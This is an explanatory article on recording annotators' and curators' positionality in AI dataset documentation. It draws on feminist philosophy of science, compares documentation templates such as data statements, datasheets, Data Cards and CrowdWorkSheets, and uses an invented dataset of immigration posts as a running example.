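# Recording positionality and multiple perspectives in AI dataset documentation

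## What positionality means and why it came into dataset documentation

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, many of which people have labelled by hand. They might label a photograph with the objects it shows, or an online comment as "toxic" or "acceptable". Dataset documentation is the text and structured fields that makers publish with a dataset so that later users can find out who made it, how and why. Older documentation often described cameras and lighting rigs in detail but left out the people who chose the categories and assigned the labels. Researchers have since asked makers to record those people's positionality too, which is how a person's social position, experience, training and commitments influence what they notice and how they judge it. The idea came to AI from qualitative social research, and much of the reasoning behind it comes from feminist philosophy of science.

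### How people make a labelled dataset

The requester is the client, company or research team that commissions the labelling and sets its rules. Curators decide what goes into the dataset, which categories it uses and how to release it. Annotators assign the labels. Data subjects are the people whose words or faces make up the material, which curators often gather from the web without asking them. In a small academic project, the same three people may be requester, curators and annotators.

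Annotators use judgement when they label data. In an invented example, 200 annotators label 5,000 forum posts about immigration as "harmful" or "not harmful". Each post is labelled by five of them, which makes 25,000 labels, or 125 per annotator if they share the work evenly.

Before collecting posts, the curators of this invented dataset have to decide what "harmful" means. It could mean hurtful to immigrants who read the post, or likely to provoke others to hurt them. Having only two categories leaves no option for "I can't tell". They then choose posts, and a search for "illegal aliens" will find different writers from a search for "undocumented workers". When they write the instructions, they must decide whether a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it counts as harmful. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes curators as the main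 authority over a language dataset because they usually recruit the annotators and write the guidelines as well as selecting the text. Users then apply the curators' categories to all the language that the dataset seems to represent, including text that the curators never saw.

Deciding whom to recruit is also a judgement, though it can look like simply buying labour. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on crowdwork, in which people do small paid tasks through an online platform. Those who post the tasks often select workers by quality scores, with little regard for what the workers know or have lived through, and the platforms' design makes workers interchangeable.

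Annotators tend to assume that the requester, who supplied the data and the categories, knows better, so they try to guess the requester's answer when a case is unclear. They also have a practical reason to do this, because their work can be rejected or go unpaid. Denton and colleagues cite a survey by Janine Berg (2015) in which this had happened to 94% of crowdworkers. A label in the invented dataset may therefore record what an annotator thought the requester would accept, so the account should include working conditions as well as background.

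When the five labels on a post differ, curators commonly take a majority vote and publish a single aggregated label. They may also compute inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how consistently annotators give the same labels, often corrected for chance. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, point out that data scientists have no standard measure of agreement and no shared threshold below which they would reject the labels, so whoever runs the project chooses both.

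### Positionality and reflexivity

Denton and colleagues use "annotator positionality" to mean the way an annotator's social identity shapes their understanding of the world. The wider definition above also includes training and commitments, and it applies to curators and requesters as well as annotators. This wider scope matters because the curators of the invented dataset decided what "harmful" meant before any annotator saw a post.

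Reflexivity is the practice of examining how one's own position and working conditions affect the work, and acting on what one finds. Everyone has a position, but reflexivity takes effort. For example, a curator might notice that nobody on the team has ever applied for a visa, and then ask people who have applied for one to review the draft instructions. Noticing the gap but changing nothing would be only partly reflexive.

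Positionality is easily confused with three related ideas, the first of which is bias. A biased label departs from some standard of correctness in a consistent direction. Positionality explains how a person came to a judgement, without settling whether the judgement was good. Suppose that a post in the invented dataset says a town has been "culturally enriched". Annotators who have had the phrase used against them as a sneer mark the post harmful, while most others let it pass. If the requester's standard is a written policy against slurs and threats, the first group's labels depart from it. If the standard is how the post affects the people it is about, the other group's labels do. The annotators' positions explain both sets of labels, but determining which set is biased requires a stated standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*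 makes a related distinction between bias as error and bias as a resource. It treats a partial outlook as a legitimate way to conduct an inquiry if the outlook avoids clear error and reveals things that its rivals miss.

Demographic categories are traits a form can record, such as age or nationality. They are hard to separate from position because they often carry real information about it. Denton and colleagues cite survey evidence that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. But they also describe how Waseem (2016) brought feminist and antiracist activists into hate speech labelling and got better-aligned models, and how Patton and colleagues (2019) showed how much local knowledge of language and gang activity mattered in labelling Twitter images from gang-involved young people in Chicago. Census questions don't record whether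 someone is an activist or knows a particular neighbourhood. Two annotators in the invented dataset could match on every demographic question and still label the "enriched" post differently because one of them used to moderate a forum where people wrote that way.

Opinion is the hardest of the three to separate from positionality, because positionality includes commitments, and a commitment is partly an opinion. Waseem's activists, for example, had opinions about racism. A useful test is what a label is based on. An annotator who marks the "enriched" post as harmful and can point to how people use the phrase elsewhere has offered evidence that a reader with opposite politics could check. An annotator who marks every post in favour of lower immigration as harmful is recording a view about policy instead of doing the task. On many posts the two will give the same label, and no one could tell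 them apart without asking for their reasons.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosophical source of positionality is an argument about objectivity. In *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway (1988) described feminists, herself included, as caught between two positions. Radical constructivists treat scientific claims as moves in a struggle for power, in which truth matters little. Feminist critical empiricists keep the idea of objectivity and want science to give a better account of the world. Haraway wanted to combine something of both, in an account where all knowledge has a history and a location but is still knowledge of a real world.

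Haraway argues from the example of vision. Every eye, camera and satellite sees from somewhere and in a particular way, so an insect's compound eye and a spy satellite pick out different things in the same field. A claim to see everything from nowhere, which she calls "the god trick", therefore hides the work of seeing. This also puts the claim beyond criticism, because nobody can hold an observer to account without being able to locate them. She concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". She does not think relativism follows, because relativists treat all positions as equal and so avoid answering for any of them, which she regards as the same trick performed from everywhere at once.

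Haraway thinks there is good reason to trust views from below, from people whom a social order disadvantages, but she denies that such views are innocent or exempt from criticism. In her account, knowledge comes from critical work on one's position, not from identity alone. People who cite her for documentation sometimes need this warning. On this view, hiring forty immigrants to label the invented dataset would not be enough to make the labels better.

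Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, turned the argument into a demand about method. Harding is a standpoint theorist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* describes standpoint theory as a family of views that start inquiry from women's lived experience, particularly of caring work. She argues that the usual ideal of objectivity is too weak. Researchers try to remove values from their results, but they find those values by noticing where competent colleagues differ, so they miss any value that the whole community shares. The usual methods also cover only the testing of hypotheses, not the earlier stage when people choose the problem and define the concepts.

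Harding's strong objectivity requires researchers to put themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as the things they study, and to examine the causes of their own beliefs as rigorously as they examine everything else. She calls this strong reflexivity, and adds that a community can do it properly only with the help of people it has marginalised.

Her point about shared values applies almost directly to datasets. If the curators and all 200 annotators of the invented dataset take "harmful" to mean "insulting", they will agree that a calm, polite post proposing that a nationality be denied hospital treatment is not harmful, and inter-annotator agreement will be high. High agreement is good evidence that people interpret a term the same way, but much weaker evidence that their interpretation is right for the dataset's purpose.

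The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Helen Longino, one of standpoint theory's serious critics. She argued that the theory can't determine which standpoints deserve privilege without circular reasoning, because picking out the better-placed observers already requires a view of what there is to see. Most standpoint theorists have since given up claims of automatic privilege and argue only that people in certain situations sometimes have an advantage on certain problems. This weaker claim is enough to justify recording who labelled a post, because that requires only that position affects what people notice. A curator who wants one group's labels to outrank another's needs a stronger premise and has to argue for it case by case.

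### When a label is right whoever gives it

If a photograph contains a human face, the label "face" is correct whatever the annotator's nationality. This is a good objection to sweeping claims about positionality, and the philosophers concerned mostly accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feminist epistemologists do not claim that simple propositions such as "grass is green" depend on the knower's gender.

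The objection is about what makes a label correct, but people also want to know who is likely to label correctly. The encyclopedia gives the example of a car mechanic. Whether the gearbox has failed does not depend on who is looking, but the mechanic is uncontroversially better placed than the owner to tell. So even where each item has one right answer, a user may have reason to ask about the annotators' training.

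Whether the objection holds depends on the task. It holds for individual labels in the face example, although somebody still had to decide whether a mask or a cartoon counts and which people's faces to collect. Medical text is a harder case. Denton and colleagues, citing Aroyo and Welty (2015), note that labels on medical texts vary surprisingly with annotators' backgrounds and experience. This variation does not show that the texts lack right answers. It may come from differences in expertise or from ambiguous sentences, and a user who knows nothing about the annotators will find it harder to tell which.

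Denton and colleagues observe that a developer may want annotators to set their lived experience aside and apply a rulebook, for instance when the dataset is meant to capture a platform's own policy on offensive language. The policy then determines which labels are correct, whoever gives them. But positionality still matters for the requester, who wrote the policy from a particular position.

The objection is weak for the invented dataset as it stands, because "harmful" is undefined. Some labels are still wrong, such as a mis-click or a verdict from someone who misread the post. But for a large share of the posts, a label has no standard to meet until a person supplies one.

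### Labels as facts and labels as readings

These cases reflect two views of what a label is. Machine learning developed around the view that labels report facts. Practitioners call the labels they train and test against "ground truth", and Cambo and Gergle argue that most methods for exploring data and evaluating models developed from the notion that a single objective truth links the data to the concept. On this view, disagreement among annotators is noise. On the second, interpretive view, a label records how a person read an item, under particular instructions and for a particular purpose. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that ground truth is manufactured through a sequence of choices, many of them invisible, and that annotators' positionality is critical in determining it.

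The best evidence for the interpretive view is that annotators' disagreement is patterned. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) summarises a decade of research on tasks such as hate speech and toxicity detection, and reports that disagreement follows annotators' identities, values and social positions. This pattern matters when labels are combined by majority vote. Suppose that every post has a right answer and that each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time. A majority of five will then be right about 94% of the time, so voting removes most of the mistakes. Suppose instead that 40 of the 200 annotators in the invented dataset recognise a certain phrase as a threat and always mark it harmful, while the rest never do. At least three of five randomly drawn annotators will belong to the forty only about 6% of the time, so the vote will label the phrase "not harmful" about 94% of the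 time. Voting can therefore remove an informed minority's judgement as effectively as it removes careless mistakes, and the aggregated label doesn't show which it removed.

This is the basis for perspectivism, the view that on some tasks differing labels are legitimate readings to keep. The view is limited to some tasks because people's choices shape every dataset, including a dataset of faces, but do not make every label open to reinterpretation. People also make many decisions in producing a thermometer, and that does not make its readings a matter of interpretation. Perspectivism is useful where disagreement follows people's positions and no agreed standard exists to settle it. It adds much less to a task such as counting cars.

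### What computer vision datasets recorded up to 2020

The best-known account of how the older view affected documentation comes from computer vision, the field that extracts information from images and video. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) studied what researchers in the field write about their data to learn what the field values. They sampled papers by task from a set of 50,694 and traced the datasets those papers used, which with some additions gave a population of 487. They then selected the 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations each, plus 100 more in proportion to the population's mix of faces, bodies and other subjects. The final sample had 114 publications for 113 datasets because they coded two ImageNet papers separately, and it spanned 1994 to 2020.

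The researchers coded each publication on 95 variables and separately read the text line by line for statements about what makes data good. The first author did most of the coding. The team checked samples of one another's work and discussed disagreements, but chose not to calculate a formal reliability score because they felt that individual codings called for interpretation. They also published their own positionality statement, explaining that all three worked on fairness in computing, did the research while at Google, and expected that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

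People annotated the data in 63 of the 114 publications. Forty of those 63 described the annotators in some way, most often as workers from a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only five reported any annotator demographics, and four reported whether the annotators were paid. Dataset authors described human judgement mainly as a source of inaccuracy to control, and bias mainly as a statistical matter of which images were included. The paper on PASCAL VOC, a widely used object recognition dataset, called its images "unbiased" because the people who took the photographs had not been doing vision research.

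Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that the field valued impartiality at the expense of positionality. They found that it also favored efficiency over care, universality over context, and work on models over work on data. Among the exceptions they found, a paper on a dataset of children's facial expressions reported the age, gender and ethnic make-up of the hundred students who had judged the pictures. The paper on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits for testing face analysis, named a board-certified surgical dermatologist as the source of the reference labels, and so used an annotator's position as a reason to trust the data.

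The counts are solid evidence of what authors published but weaker evidence of what they valued, because a paragraph can be missing due to a page limit or a convention nobody had questioned. Scheuerman and colleagues put much of the blame on conferences, journals and teaching. The sample includes many datasets of objects and scenes, for which the face-in-the-photograph objection holds and annotator demographics would have been of little use. The missing information is more troubling in datasets where people judged an expression or a person's attractiveness.

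The findings also reflect when the datasets were made. The median dataset in the sample dates from 2011, several years before researchers proposed datasheets and data statements, the documentation templates that made it routine to ask about a dataset's makers. Scheuerman and colleagues recommended that dataset authors go further and adopt the positionality statement from feminist scholarship and social computing, but said nobody should have to disclose an attribute that might endanger them.

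Practice has since changed, at least for language data and for the human preference data that developers use to tune chatbots. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) lists several datasets, such as DICES and PRISM, that include annotators' age, gender or nationality with the labels. It also lists computational methods that infer an annotator's position from their pattern of answers. In most of this work, annotators never say how their position influenced a judgement, and analysts reconstruct the connection afterwards.

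## What the standard documentation templates ask about people and viewpoints

A documentation template is a set of headings or questions for dataset makers to complete when they publish a dataset. Several research groups, most of them in the United States, began producing the best-known templates between 2017 and 2019, and each group borrowed its template's form from another field. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, trace data statements to the way social and medical researchers describe the people they study, datasheets to the sheets that come with electronic components, and the Dataset Nutrition Label to food packaging. These origins partly explain why data statements have detailed headings for people, while datasheets have detailed questions about the dataset and only a few about the people whose judgements went into it.

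None of the main templates has a question about how the makers' position influenced particular decisions, which is positionality in the full sense. Most cover part of it, such as annotators' demographics or the assumptions behind the task. Makers who want to record all of it therefore need to know what each template covers and where to put the rest.

### Data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, present a template for datasets of speech and writing. One of its nine headings covers annotators and includes the question "What are the demographic characteristics of the annotators and annotation guideline developers?" The answer should cover age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Bender and Friedman's reason is that a person's "social address" influences their experience of language,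 and so how they perceive a text. Including the guideline developers was a good decision because, in the invented dataset of immigration posts, they decided whether quoting an insult counts as harmful.

Bender and Friedman give less space to curators. They define the role and note that people discuss it less often than the annotator's, but they mention curators' demographics only as an example of what might go under "Other".

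Their worked example describes about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected for research on hate speech. Two groups labelled the tweets. For the 1,065 crowdworkers, the statement gives the platform and the regions they mostly came from, and says that nothing beyond country of residence is known. For the 16 experts, who were the activists in Waseem's study, it gives ages, genders, ethnicities, native languages and class. It also says that the researchers chose them for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism combines with racism and other disadvantages. The template has no item for commitments of this kind, but the heading was broad enough to include them.

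The same statement includes little about the curators. They gathered search terms from feminist Facebook groups and added others from their own intuition. Bender and Friedman point out that these terms clearly shaped which kinds of hate speech the dataset contains. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to a single Australian cooking show. A reader might want to know whose intuition this was, but the entry under "Other" is "N/A". The statement also gives no figure for how often the annotators disagreed, because the first version of the template had no heading for it.

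McMillan-Major and colleagues revised the template with people who build language datasets. In May 2020 they ran a three-day online workshop for 38 practitioners from 16 countries, who brought 29 datasets. In small groups, one person drafted a data statement and another interviewed them about the dataset. The researchers then studied the drafts, worksheets and recordings of the closing discussions to find where the template caused trouble, and compared the result with datasheets to look for gaps. Version 2 has 15 headings, including new ones for limitations and for funding and ethical review.

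Makers in the workshop gave more specific answers when an outsider interviewed them than when they only wrote, probably because an outsider doesn't share their assumptions. Participants from different countries also disagreed about which personal facts are sensitive. Nearly everyone in the workshop was a language technology practitioner, so the exercise was a good test of whether makers can write a data statement, but not of whether annotators or later users would find the right things in it.

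McMillan-Major and colleagues also included a short "researcher stance" in their paper. In it, they describe themselves as computational linguists and an information scientist who work in the United States and had all helped develop documentation toolkits before. They did not add a heading for a researcher stance to the template.

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) expand the template to 17 headings in the third and current version, *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They keep the guideline developers under "annotator demographic" and add the number of annotators and their proficiency in the language. The "Metadata" heading now includes a link to measures of inter-annotator agreement, next to links to the guidelines and to a description of how the annotators worked and what they earned. Funding and conflicts of interest go under a separate heading.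 The template includes curators' names, affiliations and roles, but not their backgrounds or views. McMillan-Major's *Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources (C3DAR)* offers a companion toolkit for projects that a language community leads or co-designs, which the community and the technical team can fill in together.

Some of the guide's advice limits what a user can learn about viewpoints. To protect annotators' privacy, McMillan-Major and Bender tell makers to report demographics for the dataset as a whole, not for each person. A user of the invented dataset could then learn that 30 of the 200 annotators were immigrants, but not how those 30 had labelled any post. For labels that software produced, the guide asks for demographic information about the software's training data, as far as possible. A team that labels posts with a commercial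 language model will rarely be able to get this, and should follow the guide's general rule of stating plainly what is unknown.

### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in 2018, provides a template for documenting any kind of data. Its several dozen questions cover a dataset from the reasons for making it to its maintenance after release. They ask which team created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. They also ask who helped collect the data, such as students or crowdworkers, and how much they were paid. No question asks about the background of either group. Gebru and colleagues mention Bender and Friedman's point that annotators' native language and socioeconomic status may matter for language data, and they expect dataset makers in each field to add such questions.

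There is no question about disagreement among annotators either. The closest is "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" A curator of the invented dataset could answer that annotators split three to two on many posts, but that would treat their differing judgements as errors. Another question, about whether the makers saved the "raw" data from before cleaning and labelling, could prompt someone to keep the 25,000 individual labels. But "raw" suggests unprocessed text or images, so many makers would answer without thinking of labels.

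Datasheets do more to encourage reflection. Gebru and colleagues list underlying assumptions among the things dataset makers should think about. They want makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and they oppose automating the answers because that would take away the chance to think.

An early draft grouped the legal and ethical questions in one section, which product teams at two large technology companies tended to avoid. The researchers then moved these questions to the stages of the work where they arose. Teams might well avoid a single box headed "Your positionality" too. Questions placed beside the relevant decisions, such as who chose the search terms and what they knew about the subject, would be harder to skip.

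### Data Cards and the Dataset Nutrition Label

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed the *Data Cards* template at Google over two years, working with 12 teams on 22 cards. Each card is a structured summary of a dataset for readers with different levels of expertise, from engineers to policy staff. The template covers 31 themes, including the publishers and funders, the labelling process, and "adjudication policies", meaning the instructions to annotators and the rules for handling differences between them. One theme covers the human attributes of the people the data represents, but none covers the dataset makers' own backgrounds.

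The most useful idea for recording viewpoints is a division of questions into three levels of detail. Pushkarna and colleagues illustrate it with sensitive human attributes:

- A "telescope" is a tick-box question that fits any dataset, such as whether it contains attributes like race or religion.
- A "periscope" adds facts about the particular dataset, such as whether the makers collected each attribute on purpose.
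- A "microscope" asks for the reasoning, such as why the makers included the attribute and how that might affect use.

"Data Cards" reports that telescopes, its overview questions, were the easiest to answer but relatively less useful to readers. Microscopes, which ask about the decisions and assumptions behind a dataset, were the hardest because dataset makers had to put unstated knowledge into words. Positionality belongs almost entirely among the microscopes. A tick-box can record that a team includes an immigrant, but explaining how that affected the definition of "harmful" takes prose.

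Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, a set of templates and exercises for writing cards, includes a summary table with the number of human and algorithmic labels and the average number of labels per item. It also encourages makers to explain how they defined expertise in annotators and to describe alternatives they considered and rejected. A curator of the invented dataset could use the prompt about alternatives to explain why there was no "can't tell" option, but the prompts do not cover the position of whoever made that decision.

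One of Pushkarna and colleagues' case studies shows how such explanations come about. A team had labelled people in 30,000 photographs by perceived gender and perceived age range, with 100,000 boxes drawn around them. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the internal reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable or why annotators had chosen it. The makers, who knew the data well, had not thought to explain this. They traced it to the size of the boxes, 30% of which took up less than 1% of their image, and added a section about this to the card. Another team, working on translation, had to agree on what "perceived gender" meant before they could finish their card, and said that the feedback would have been more useful at the design stage.

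The Dataset Nutrition Label is meant to help people choose a dataset quickly. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a web page with an overview, a pane of background information that takes many of its questions from datasheets, and a pane of alerts. When the user selects an intended use, the page shows the known problems for that use, coloured by whether there is a way to reduce them. The paper describes no questions about annotators' backgrounds or disagreement. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, outlines a third generation that adds badges for facts such as whether the dataset has been through ethical review.

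The alerts are still a good way to deliver information about viewpoints. For the invented dataset, someone who selected "moderating a forum used by recent immigrants" could see a warning that few of the annotators were immigrants while choosing the dataset, without having to find it on the ninth page of a data statement. But someone would first have to collect that information, and the label does not prompt anyone to do so.

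### CrowdWorkSheets

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) deals only with annotation by crowdworkers, and of the standard templates it covers viewpoints most thoroughly. It grew out of the same research on crowdwork as Denton and colleagues' survey. Its 25 questions cover task design, annotator selection, the platform, label analysis and release.

Dataset makers first describe the subjective aspects of the task and then answer "What assumptions do you make about annotators?" The questions about selecting annotators include "Are there certain perspectives that should be privileged?" and another about perspectives that would be harmful to include. Makers also say whether the annotators include members of the communities that a model trained on the data might affect. A curator of the invented dataset who wants to give extra weight to immigrants' readings has to say so here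 and explain how they found those annotators. A curator who answers that no perspective should be privileged, but then settles the labels by majority vote, has still chosen how to weigh perspectives.

In a separate set of questions on disagreement, dataset makers report whether they looked for patterns in it, what might have caused those patterns, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. Answering the last question for the invented dataset would reveal the majority vote and the minority readings it removed. The questions on working conditions cover pay, whether annotators could communicate with the requester instead of guessing what answer was wanted, and whether that communication changed the labels.

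These questions are all about the annotators, not the people asking them. The gap shows in Díaz and colleagues' own hypothetical case study, in which a team labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity and wants to exclude people who take part in hateful online communities. The team picks several tweets that "we agreed were unambiguously toxic" and screens out anyone who does not label them as toxic. This may be a sensible way to remove hostile or careless workers, but it also means that the team's own reading of the tweets decides who may annotate, and the template has no question about who is on the team.

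Such a screen could badly skew the invented dataset. Suppose the curators choose test posts full of slurs because that is what they consider harmful. Almost every careful annotator will pass. But if the curators also include a polite post that they are sure is harmless, they will exclude the people who see something wrong with it. Agreement among the remaining annotators will then be misleadingly high. The curators could answer all 25 questions honestly without mentioning that they had all read that post the same way.

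### Croissant and machine-readable fields

These templates produce documents for people to read. Croissant, a format from the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, instead describes a dataset in named fields that search engines and machine-learning software can process. A responsible-AI extension from 2024 adds about twenty optional fields, including the annotation platform, the number of annotations per item, annotators' demographics, and known biases and limitations. A field for the analysis of annotations covers disagreement between demographic groups and the relation between individual answers and final labels, in wording close to that of CrowdWorkSheets. No field covers curators' backgrounds or how they influenced the dataset.

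Fields let software compare thousands of datasets. Bender and Friedman imagined researchers using data statements this way to find language communities with no data. A similar search could look for hate speech datasets that had no annotators from the targeted groups. These searches work only if dataset makers fill in the fields in comparable ways.

For example, the curators of the invented dataset might write: "None of us has ever applied for a visa. Two people who had done so reviewed our instructions, and we dropped the rule that polite posts are harmless after they objected." As a field, this might become "curators with migration experience: 0". The number is correct, but it leaves out the review, the objection and the changed rule, which showed how the curators' position had affected the labels and what they had done about it. The number might even mislead, since it would be the same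 for a team that had noticed the gap and one that had not. A Croissant field can hold a paragraph of text, but people who want to filter and count will tend to favour short answers from a fixed list.

The designers of the older templates mostly resisted this pressure. McMillan-Major and colleagues argue that formatting data statements for machines would probably make them harder for people to read, although they recommend standard codes for languages. Pushkarna and colleagues welcome automation for statistics, but report that readers strongly opposed automating fields that contain assumptions or reasons. The sensible arrangement is to put facts such as the number of annotators in fields, keep the positionality statement as prose, and link to it from the machine-readable file.

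People may also leave out information when a form makes it optional. The dataset card template of the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, requires a description of the people or systems that created the source data. Its section on annotations, which covers guidelines and inter-annotator statistics, is optional. For the invented dataset, the template would require a description of the forum's writers but not of the 200 people who judged their writing.

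### What conferences and the EU AI Act require

In 2018 Bender and Friedman imagined the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for language technology, proposing compulsory data statements in 2026. In their scenario, the rule takes effect two years later with strict, standardised fields. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls sharply because editors reject them for missing or inadequate statements. Other researchers stop making datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman had no data on this risk, but their scenario is a good reason to offer help with documentation before enforcing a requirement.

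Authors who submit to ACL conferences must complete a checklist on responsible research. In the 2025 version, those who used human annotators state whether they reported the instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and ethical review, as well as the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics. Authors can answer "no" and give a reason. The checklist has no question about the authors' own position.

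NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, recommended in 2021 and 2022 that papers in its datasets track come with a datasheet, a data statement or a nutrition label, according to McMillan-Major and colleagues. In 2025 the track began requiring a Croissant file for new datasets. The conference's general checklist that year covered documentation of new datasets and, for crowdsourced work, the instructions and pay given to workers. An author could meet all of these recommendations and requirements without describing any annotator's background.

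Article 10 of the EU AI Act has legal force, but it applies to a narrower group, the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must manage their training, validation and testing data appropriately, with attention to design choices, the data's origin, annotation and labelling, and assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. They must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to discrimination. The Act's annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets and labelling procedures.

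The requirement about assumptions comes closest to positionality. A provider using the invented dataset would have to say what "harmful" was supposed to measure, but not who decided this or how their background affected the decision. A requester's position could still come up during the examination for bias, if somebody thought to look for it.

Article 10 would not cover many uses of the invented dataset. Ordinary forum moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though an immigration authority that used the data to build a system for assessing applicants could well be covered. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the current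 consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

### Choosing a template for the invented dataset

The table compares what the templates cover. A column for positionality statements would be empty in every row.

| Template | Curators and requesters | Annotators | Disagreement | Decisions and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements, Version 3 | Names, affiliations and roles; funding; demographics of guideline developers | Demographics, number, training, pay | Link to agreement measures | Reasons for selecting texts; challenges and limitations |
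| Datasheets | Team, client and funder | Type of worker and pay | No specific question | Purpose, sampling, cleaning, unsuitable uses |
| Data Cards | Publishers and funders | Labelling process; criteria for expertise | Rules for handling differences | Reasons and rejected alternatives |
| Dataset Nutrition Label, second generation | Background questions, many from datasheets | None described | None described | Alerts for each intended use |
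| CrowdWorkSheets | None | Selection, demographics, pay, communication | Patterns, causes, and the relation of individual to final labels | Wording of the task; assumptions about annotators; perspectives favoured or excluded |
| Croissant, responsible-AI fields | None | Demographics, platform, annotations per item | One text field | Collection and annotation methods, biases, limitations |

A Version 3 data statement is the best main document for the invented dataset. The posts are language data, so users need to know which varieties of English they contain, where they came from and how the curators selected them. CrowdWorkSheets has no questions about any of this. A datasheet would cover the source and selection but not the guideline developers' backgrounds, which matter a lot when the key term has no agreed definition.

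However, the data statement has too little detail about the labelling. Five annotators labelled each post and a majority vote decided the label, so users need to know how the annotators differed and what happened to the minority labels. The curators should also answer the CrowdWorkSheets questions and link to the answers from "Metadata", where Version 3 already has a place for a link to a description of the annotation process. They should use the prompt about rejected alternatives from the Data Cards Playbook too, since leaving out "can't tell" may have changed many labels.

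The positionality statement can go under "Other", which McMillan-Major and Bender reserve for information that fits nowhere else. Since few readers get that far, the curators should also mention it in the executive summary, which goes into any paper that uses the dataset. A short Croissant file can hold the counts and a link to the full text.

This is a lot of documentation for 5,000 posts, so a small team might reasonably answer only the CrowdWorkSheets questions on task design, annotator selection and disagreement. If the 200 annotators had been counting cars in photographs, a datasheet with a clear rule about half-hidden cars would have been enough.

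## Writing a positionality statement for a dataset

A positionality statement is a published explanation by the makers of a dataset of how their position affected their decisions. None of the main templates has a heading for one, so curators have to borrow the form from research articles. Karhulahti, Rohlfing and Cole (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, compare a positionality statement to a description of laboratory materials. An anthropologist's field notes contain only a small part of what happened, so readers need to know something about the person who selected it. Much the same is true of dataset curators, who make more small choices about search terms, examples and borderline posts than they could write down.

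### Current practice

Positionality statements have been rare even in research on diversity, where readers might most expect them. De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, looked for them in 131 studies of diversity in software engineering published up to May 2020. None contained the word "positionality" or "reflexivity". One had a subsection headed "Position Statement", and four discussed the authors' position indirectly. In one of those four, a survey about gender and performance, the authors noted that their team had two women and two men to guard against biased interpretation.

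The practice was probably even rarer in the rest of the field, since people who study diversity have more reason than most to think about their own position. In 2024 de Sousa and colleagues also surveyed the people who wrote these studies, though only 21 of the 285 they could reach replied. The obstacles they identified included a belief within the field that it is objective, and double-anonymous review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

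Positionality statements have spread quickly elsewhere. In 2024 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, recommended that authors include one, and many more did. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) analysed all the statements published at the conference from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but some authors listed identities without discussing any effect on the research, and others used identity to excuse choices of method. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (Singh, Dechant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eleven years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and surveyed 75 researchers. It found that researchers often see the statements as box-ticking and seldom discuss how their position influenced the work.

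### From first draft to release

Curators should write the first draft before they collect any data. Karhulahti and colleagues call reflections at this stage auxiliary hypotheses, meaning explicit assumptions about how a researcher's subjectivity might affect the results. The curators of the invented dataset of immigration posts might write, "We all think of harm as insult, so we may overlook harmful posts that are polite." This prediction could be wrong, but the curators can still act on it by asking someone else to read the instructions.

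*Reading up on the purpose, pros and cons of positionality statements* (Glessmer, 2024) collects prompts that can help with drafting a statement. For example, Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall (2023) suggest that researchers ask why they chose their research question over another, and whether they are better placed to study it than someone else. Dataset curators could ask the same questions about their categories.

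They then need to connect each disclosure to a decision it affected or plausibly could have affected, and leave out any fact they can't connect to one. Karhulahti and colleagues give the example of a psychiatric interview study, where it probably matters whether the researchers have clinical training. For the invented dataset, the curators' experience of the immigration system and their views on immigration policy are relevant, but whether they have children probably isn't.

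Once a dataset's creators have described their views, the next step is to explain what they did to limit the influence of those views. *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines*, a paper on preparing evidence for health guidelines, gives a good example from a review of research on antenatal care. Before they started, the reviewers all believed that formal care focuses too much on clinical procedures and risk, and too little on the psychological and social side of pregnancy. They therefore used methods designed to find evidence against this belief. Readers learn what the reviewers expected, in which direction this might have biased their conclusions, and what they did to counter it.

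At release, the curators compare the draft with what happened, using the decision log they kept while building the dataset. They should keep predictions that proved wrong, because leaving them out would exaggerate how well the curators knew themselves. They should also date the statement and revise it for each new version of the dataset, since a new funder or group of annotators can change whose position matters.

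### Whose position to include

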